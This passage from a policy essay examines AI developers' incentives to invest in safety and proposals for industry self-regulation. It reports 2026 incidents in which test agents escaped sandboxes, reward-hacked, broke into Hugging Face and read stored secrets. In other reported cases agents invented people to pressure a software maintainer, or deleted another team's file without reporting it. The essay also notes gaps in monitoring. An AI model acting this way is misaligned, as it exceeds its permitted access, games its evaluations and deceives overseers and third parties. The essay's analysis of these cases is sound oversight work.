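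Whether safety research is underfunded depends on the value of the next project, so even with a perfect definition of safety research, a low share of the budget would not by itself prove underinvestment. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, while a useful safety study may need little, so 3% of the budget could in principle pay for every worthwhile study. But a third of the budget could still be too little if the remaining problems were severe and more money would help solve them. Safety research may also be short of experienced people or good ideas, in which case a sudden increase in funding would mostly raise salaries.

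Refused requests are more informative than averages because they concern the next project a team would have done. If managers rejected well-designed experiments for lack of computing power, the company was probably leaving useful work undone. Fortune's report of OpenAI's refusals is therefore more informative than any headcount, although every research team wants more chips and Fortune's sources may have had a grievance. A developer could provide much better evidence by publishing how many safety proposals it rejected, what they would have cost and why it rejected them.

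### What a researcher gains and risks

An AI company has incentives to underinvest in safety research, and the way it pays its researchers can give them the same incentives. Many researchers hold shares in their company, which give them a stake in its profits but not in the harm to outsiders. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $500 billion that October, when current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $3 million in March would have been worth about $5 million in October. Staff shareholdings are well documented, but there is little evidence on how much they affect what researchers choose to study.

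Recruitment, however, gives companies some incentive to take safety seriously. Fortune (2024) reported that a reputation for doing so helps companies attract AI talent, and that Anthropic had benefited most. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Researchers who can easily change jobs can reward a careful employer by joining it, at least while one is hiring.

Researchers may also get more professional credit for work on capabilities than for work on safety. A new ability can become a product, whereas a safety test that finds nothing attracts little notice and one that finds a problem may delay a launch. The evidence for this is thin and mostly anecdotal. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Brundage cited constraints on publishing when he resigned from OpenAI. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* relays complaints from safety researchers at Google DeepMind about difficulty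 getting resources or permission to publish. Neither source is a survey or compares safety staff with their colleagues in capabilities research. Leading conferences now accept far more safety papers than they did in 2020, which is an encouraging trend for research in universities.

Researchers outside the companies often need a developer's permission to study its newest models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers' pre-release findings fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need its prior approval, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Testers who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, though it is harder to show that this has changed any results. METR published its own report on an OpenAI model and said that the company's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

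The risks of speaking out are the best documented of these incentives. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though his equity made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

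### Remedies aimed at researchers

Public grants can fund research that wouldn't earn back its cost for any company. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project, along with cloud computing. Grants can't match the equity that frontier developers offer, so they will mainly help people who already prefer independence. The Alignment Project's grants also aren't wholly separate from the industry, because its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

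Researchers need more than funding to study an unreleased model, because the developer controls access. Anyone can download and study open-weight models, but Epoch AI finds that these trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Guaranteed access would solve this problem if a public body chose the researchers and the developer could not exclude its critics. The developer would reasonably worry about theft, so the most sensitive work would have to happen in a secure facility.

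Outside testers also need protection from the companies they test. Looking for flaws often means trying to make a model misbehave, which can breach the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with independent reviewers deciding who qualifies. Researchers could then run useful tests without risking their access. The promises would be voluntary, though, and someone would still have to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as researchers.

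AI companies have been slow to publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only developer to have done so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer on a product team who found a problem might have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The bill would also cover contractors and stop companies from using contracts to waive these protections.

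Whistleblower laws work best when there is a clear rule to report against. An employee who sees a company falsify a test result has an obvious complaint, but one who thinks a risk threshold is recklessly high may have only a disagreement with a manager to report, because there is no agreed standard for where the threshold should be.

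## What have companies done when safety was costly?

The theory predicts that when care becomes expensive, a developer will keep the precautions that cost it little, weaken those that would let a rival get ahead, and take the least care to prevent harm to outsiders. Several episodes from 2026 allow a rough check of these predictions, though none is a clean experiment.

### Promises that depend on rivals

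Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Early versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also warned that the company might drop important commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

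The reasoning behind such clauses works better for misuse than for accidents. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for cybercrime, and a rival's equally capable model has no safeguards. If 95 of them would switch to the rival's model, a developer's own safeguards stop only five. But if careless testing gives each of two developers a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident is about 4%, and either developer can roughly halve it by being careful, even if the other stays careless. A clause that covers both kinds of risk lets a company give up precautions against accidents that would still have worked.

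Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The original, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to add stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold, and not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new version lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the second list on its own.

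Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by the state of the science. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that the US government had made little progress on safety, and that the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. For example, it cited a RAND report that found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

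Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, states the competitive reason most plainly. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

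An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises, depending on what its competitors do:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
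- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI's contribution to research has doubled the pace of progress.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the models of competition. In the Armstrong model, a leader far enough ahead chooses full safety anyway, while one barely ahead takes large risks. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but whoever is in charge at the time would make that decision.

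Conditional promises could still be valuable if several developers made them. If two companies each promised to match the other's precautions, both would have to be careful, as long as each could see what the other was doing. Anthropic concedes that it often will not know which scenario applies.

Critics disagreed about how bad the revision was. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated it as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was more sympathetic, because it considered honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't keep. GovAI also liked two additions: a public roadmap of safety goals, on which Anthropic will grade its own progress, and a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts will sometimes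 review with few or no redactions. But GovAI noted that the new measures still rely largely on self-reporting, and feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

That fear is reasonable, because other companies had copied Anthropic before. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted four developers that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, although the count doesn't show who influenced whom.

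The revision fits the theory fairly well. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, found the cost reasonable, and still promises to maintain them, but it dropped a commitment that might later have caused it to fall behind its competitors. Competition is only part of the explanation, though, since a company with no rivals would also have struggled to apply ambiguous thresholds.

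### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Trout's example of an accident that hurts outsiders is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. A milder version of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of its AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

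According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explained that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

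OpenAI had several warnings:

- Late May: Agents in training reached the internet without permission and left one another notes on a shared software service. An internal team noticed some of this.
- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- 5 July: After an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the software service. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
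- 7 July: Hacking tests resumed. Agents got onto the internet again the next day.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.
- 19–21 July: Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the notes between agents. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave another reason in a blog post quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models.

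The test and the training also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it exploited a flaw to get access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

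OpenAI already had a system that reviews what agents do in its products. When it later ran that system on some of the agents' activity, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI turns off some safeguards in these tests because they would hide what a model can do, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not have lowered the models' scores.

Outsiders criticised OpenAI's security and openness. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after someone had notified the FBI. It also reported that Sam Altman was in Washington a week after the disclosure, pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Fortune (2026) that the company should share far more detail and called for more visibility into how developers use their own AI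 internally. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that OpenAI "screwed up really badly", but dismissed the idea that companies set their models up to fail (Schneier on Security, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, assessed the agents' behaviour, but Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) still found gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed.

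After the break-in became public, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and in late August it was still delaying the release of its next model, Astra. These measures disrupted its work far more than pausing one test on 27 June would have.

The company's apparent lack of care over harm to outsiders can't fully explain this, because the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, which it had a strong incentive to protect. Staff who had correctly judged the danger would have stopped the test out of self-interest, so misjudgement probably mattered at least as much as the company's weaker incentive to prevent harm to outsiders.

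### An institute with nothing to sell

Britain's AISI doesn't sell models or compete for customers, yet it had a similar failure later the same month. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026).

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused,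 and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to see what the models could do, so the agents had not escaped. Anthropic emphasised in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that these conditions didn't represent any of its production models. AISI agrees but also admits mistakes. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and some misconfigured prompts led agents to treat the task as having no permitted solution.

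The agents' unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced its own incident. AISI exists to anticipate this kind of behaviour and had just had a public warning, but it still left the agents with internet access. Commercial pressure can't explain that, because AISI wasn't competing for profit. It does have other reasons to take risks, since it learns more about what models can do from realistic tests.

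AISI stopped every related test and isolated the machines within about an hour of seeing the problem, whereas OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the June alert. This difference could be a sign that commercial incentives affect how an organisation reacts to a warning, though the comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI. Its alert concerned activity inside its own network, while AISI could already see an agent targeting a real project. In October AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

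Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Four organisations with different cultures and finances had related failures. A shared cause seems likely, and AISI says its choice of settings had been common practice. This is an argument for a safety standard that covers testing itself, since even with better incentives, no one would have known which common practice had become dangerous.

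### A customer that penalised restraint

Brundage hopes that government departments will refuse to buy from careless developers. In 2026 the Pentagon did nearly the opposite when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions.

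Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

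The government's argument has some force, because an army that relies on a model has reason to worry that the supplier could change the model's behavior during an operation. Still, a developer watching the case would learn that it can lose more than the contract in dispute if it limits how customers use its models. Those limits may also fail to prevent the use they were meant to prevent if a competitor accepts the customer's terms.

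The dispute shows that a company will sometimes hold to a restriction at considerable cost, which a pure profit motive doesn't easily explain. But the dispute was about how a customer may use a model, and a company that is firm about that might still be lax about how much testing or security the model needs.

### Similar pressure, different results

Competition doesn't seem to determine how careful developers are. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, suggests that companies in the same race get different results. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report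 it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. A developer can evidently do much better than its rivals while staying competitive. But the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the results also depend on the particular model, and a single score is a poor measure of how much a company cares about safety.

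OpenAI has the best scores in the table only months after its agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. It may have improved its training because of the incident, which would suggest that a damaging public failure can change a company's priorities. Or its models may behave well on ordinary tasks and badly on extremely hard ones. In July, the agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

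Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce this kind of cheating, because customers won't keep paying for an agent that deletes their files. Gray Swan's test therefore covers a part of safety that the market already rewards. The gaps between companies could be larger or smaller for rare disasters that mostly hurt third parties.

The AI Safety Index covers company practices instead of model behaviour. Its July 2026 edition shows large differences in openness, since four of the nine developers did not answer the survey. Even the more open companies fall well short of what the Future of Life Institute wants. Its previous assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all lacked a comprehensive strategy for controlling highly capable systems, according to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* (2025). Stelling and colleagues found a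 similar pattern in the company frameworks they graded.

### Could existing methods have prevented these incidents?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, is a safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its summary states that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods". It adds that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt the best practices and are more accountable for doing so.

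If this is right, it supports the idea of an incentive gap, because a company that could have prevented harm with known methods can't blame the state of the science. But the summary doesn't name or count the incidents. The report's clearest example is sexual abuse imagery, where the contributors consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is that companies haven't adopted common standards and safeguards.

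The Hugging Face case partly fits the claim. OpenAI could not have fixed a software flaw that was still unknown, but without any new science it could have run the existing review system during tests and stopped after the first alerts. It could also have looked for impossible tasks in the hacking test and removed them, since the test's creators had said there might be some.

The right decision looks easier in hindsight than it was at the time, because large companies get many security alerts and most turn out to be harmless. Suppose that pausing a test in response to an alert costs $100,000 and a break-in does $50 million of harm. Pausing is then worthwhile for society if at least one in 500 alerts would otherwise lead to a break-in. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would pause only if at least one in 50 would. If the true rate were between one in 500 and one in 50,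 a well-informed company would ignore alerts that society would want it to act on, because of this incentive gap.

These incidents can't show how often that happens. There are only a few, each had several causes, and people know about them because a victim or the organisation itself came forward. Counting incidents would be a bad way to rank companies, because a developer that monitors its tests poorly or keeps quiet about what it finds will appear to have a better record than one that looks for problems and reports them.

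Records of how companies made particular decisions would be more useful. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff may have thought the agents were harmless, or they may have seen a danger and been reluctant to delay the work. Better training and clearer rules for when to stop a test would help with the first problem, but the second would require changing what staff and their managers gain or lose by stopping.

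## Can the industry write and enforce its own standards?

AI developers have made several joint promises about safety, and none has carried a penalty. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. SaferAI graded the twelve companies that published frameworks, and all of them did badly on defining how much risk they would accept, which was the core of the promise. The six signatories that had published nothing paid no fine and remained free to sell their models.

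Companies are still making promises of this kind. In December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is more specific, because each company promises to bring in an outside auditor. President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Amazon, which also trains its own models, did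 not sign. The companies made four commitments:

- Internal controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that stop it from hacking into other systems.
- Internal monitoring by staff with enough authority to act on what they find.
- An independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work.
- A committee of the company's board, which reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors.

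Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce any of this. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, so they are "really going to be policing each other". Fear of ruin does give developers a reason to be careful, but they can lose no more than the company is worth, however much harm they cause. Companies also need to see what their rivals are doing to police each other, but under the accord each company's audit reports go to its own board.

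Reactions to the accord were mixed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to. The accord changes little where that is true. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and the text leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law later.

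The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has agreed to do.

| Due by | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
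| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying |

The dates improve on the September text by making it easier to notice when a company has done nothing. However, the auditors must be in place a month before the standards they will presumably check. Those standards are internal, so six auditors could check six different things. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

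A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its leaders is building a system for developers to report breaches and hacks. The leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

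### How FINRA makes brokers comply

Most plans for something stronger borrow from FINRA, a private body that regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by them. Its power comes from a federal law that requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it.

FINRA writes rules for roughly 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers more than $12 million for failures that included outages and misleading information. Expulsion is the most serious penalty because an expelled firm can't lawfully keep dealing with the public. FINRA can also bar individuals from the industry, so managers who break the rules risk their own careers as well as the firm's money.

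The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. Those firms can then go to court.

Compulsory membership matters because a voluntary body can't enforce a penalty larger than the value of belonging to it. If membership is worth $20 million to a company and the body fines it $50 million, the company will resign. In the two-firm race described earlier, a firm gained 23 by rushing past its rival. A voluntary body could deter that only if membership were worth more than 23 to the firm, or more than 46 if the body caught half of the firms that rushed. When membership is compulsory, resigning means closing the business, so the penalty can be as large as the value of the business.

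Voluntary membership in a standards body can work if staying out is expensive. Congress authorised FINRA's predecessor in 1938 and let its members refuse outsiders the discounts that brokers gave one another. This gave brokers a financial reason to join, and Congress did not make membership compulsory for the remaining firms until 1983. An AI standards body might attract members in a similar way if government departments bought only from member firms, or if insurers charged those firms less.

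### The AI versions

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit their frontier models up to 30 days before release to a US-led standards body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States. AI companies would fund the body, a board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the body would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

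A compulsory 30-day wait would put a developer at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one. A developer that is two months ahead loses half of its lead if it waits alone, but keeps all of it if every developer has to wait.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to the story, which Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking would help AI companies set the standards. It was unclear which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

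AI companies had their own reasons to want a regulator. An executive order had just set up a voluntary 30-day government review of the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but the review could not block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained. Yet that same month, June, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought these demands were excessive. A regulator with published tests would at least have told them in advance what they had to pass. Claims Journal reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised Hassabis's plan.

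The federal version then stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed it, according to 李 (Li)'s *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

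The three companies had already been discussing a joint body, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September. OpenAI confirmed the work and traced the idea to Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, the companies had not announced a launch.

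The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be left out of the first round of evaluations, though the Authority could include them later if their models became capable enough.

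If the Authority does certify auditors, it may do so too late for the White House accord. The accord's signatories have to hire auditors by 31 December, so they may choose ones that nobody has certified.

### Which of FINRA's powers are missing?

The plans differ most in whether a developer can refuse to take part.

| | Who pays | Who must join | Who can block a release | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
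| FINRA | Member firms | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Not applicable, but FINRA can suspend or expel a firm | The SEC |
| White House accord | Each company hires its own auditor | Nobody; six companies volunteered | Nobody | A federal task force, with no penalties in the accord |
| Hassabis's proposal | AI companies | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Possibly the body, once review is compulsory | The federal government |
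| Treasury-backed plan | Undecided | Not reported | Not reported | The SEC, in an undecided role |
| Standards Authority | Not reported | Undecided | Nobody, as far as reports show | Nobody in government |

The White House accord has no shared rulebook, compulsory membership, fines or threat of expulsion. Its signatories' main reason to comply is to avoid bad press or annoying an administration that has shown it can make trouble for them. The threat from the administration is real, but nobody can say in advance what would trigger it.

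Hassabis's proposal would eventually have the most important power, because a developer that refused review would lose the American market. Control over releases is less useful against a company that is careless while training a model. Also, if a developer only had to take the tests, rather than pass them, it could fail and still release the model.

The Treasury-backed plan had a supervisor, but its powers had not been settled. An executive order would also have given it a weaker legal basis than the act of Congress behind FINRA. The president can direct federal agencies, but probably couldn't have forced private developers to join a new body without an existing law that allowed it.

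The Standards Authority, as reported, has the least in common with FINRA. It might expel a member, but that company could keep selling its models. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out its enforcement powers, so the founders could still add contracts under which members agree to pay fines. Members would sign one only if they expected the benefits of belonging to exceed any fines they might have to pay.

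Some members of Congress would rather give the government the power to block a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could stop dangerous models.

### The case for self-regulation

An abstract by the law professor Kevin Frazier, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), sets out the argument for delegating substantial authority to private experts. The argument is that government has less expertise in AI than developers do, that its rule-making is too slow for the field, and that the science of testing models needs investment on a scale that existing public institutions aren't well suited to provide. Frazier considers the argument serious but incomplete.

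Expertise is the most convincing argument for self-regulation. The companies employ many of the people who know how a frontier model behaves before release, and an industry-funded body could offer them salaries closer to what the companies pay. Hiring them would not make them impartial, but a regulator that doesn't understand the tests can't be usefully strict.

The industry can also write standards quickly, though how quickly depends on what the companies have to agree on. The accord's signatories expect to have standards in place about four months after signing, whereas ISO estimates three years for one of its standards. The signatories can move that fast partly because each company writes its own standards. A body that needed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to accept the same pass mark would take longer, and one that included Meta and Nvidia might take longer still, since their chief executives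 opposed the federal plan.

Companies may also want rules that bind their rivals. In the two-firm race, both firms did better when both were careful than when both rushed, so they would have reason to fund a body that required both to be careful. This works only if the body covers every serious competitor. Three careful members would still be tempted to rush if Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer could overtake them.

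### Whose losses would the body count?

Even a perfectly run industry body would close only part of the incentive gap. In the earlier example, a safeguard against a $5 trillion disaster was worth $0.2 billion to the developer and $2.5 billion to society. If $600 billion of the harm fell on other developers, the safeguard would be worth $0.5 billion to the industry as a whole.

If the safeguard costs $0.4 billion, the developer won't buy it on its own, but a body acting for the whole industry would require it. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, the industry is better off without it, so a body that serves its members has no reason to require it, even though society would gain two and a half times what it costs. Members may care about outsiders for other reasons, and a body with independent governors might require the safeguard anyway. But the more a body requires measures that cost the industry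 more than they save it, the more it needs the power to compel compliance.

The members of an industry standards body may not pursue the interests of the whole industry. Large developers can afford expensive tests more easily than small ones, so they may favour rules that keep competitors out. Li reports that some people in the industry fear this, especially for open-source developers, who might have little part in writing the standards. Applying the rules above a threshold based on what a model can do, rather than on who built it, would help by exempting small developers with weaker models, but a small company with a highly capable model would still face the full cost.

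Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws a similar lesson from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

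Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008, shows why the limits of a regulator's authority matter. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Madoff's brokerage firm but didn't find the fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA said lay outside its authority. The SEC also missed it despite several tips, so public supervision doesn't guarantee detection either. An AI body that reviewed models only before release would have a similar gap in its oversight. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the body might never have reviewed it.

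### Five design questions

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, accepts that a body modelled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but lists five questions that its designers would have to settle:

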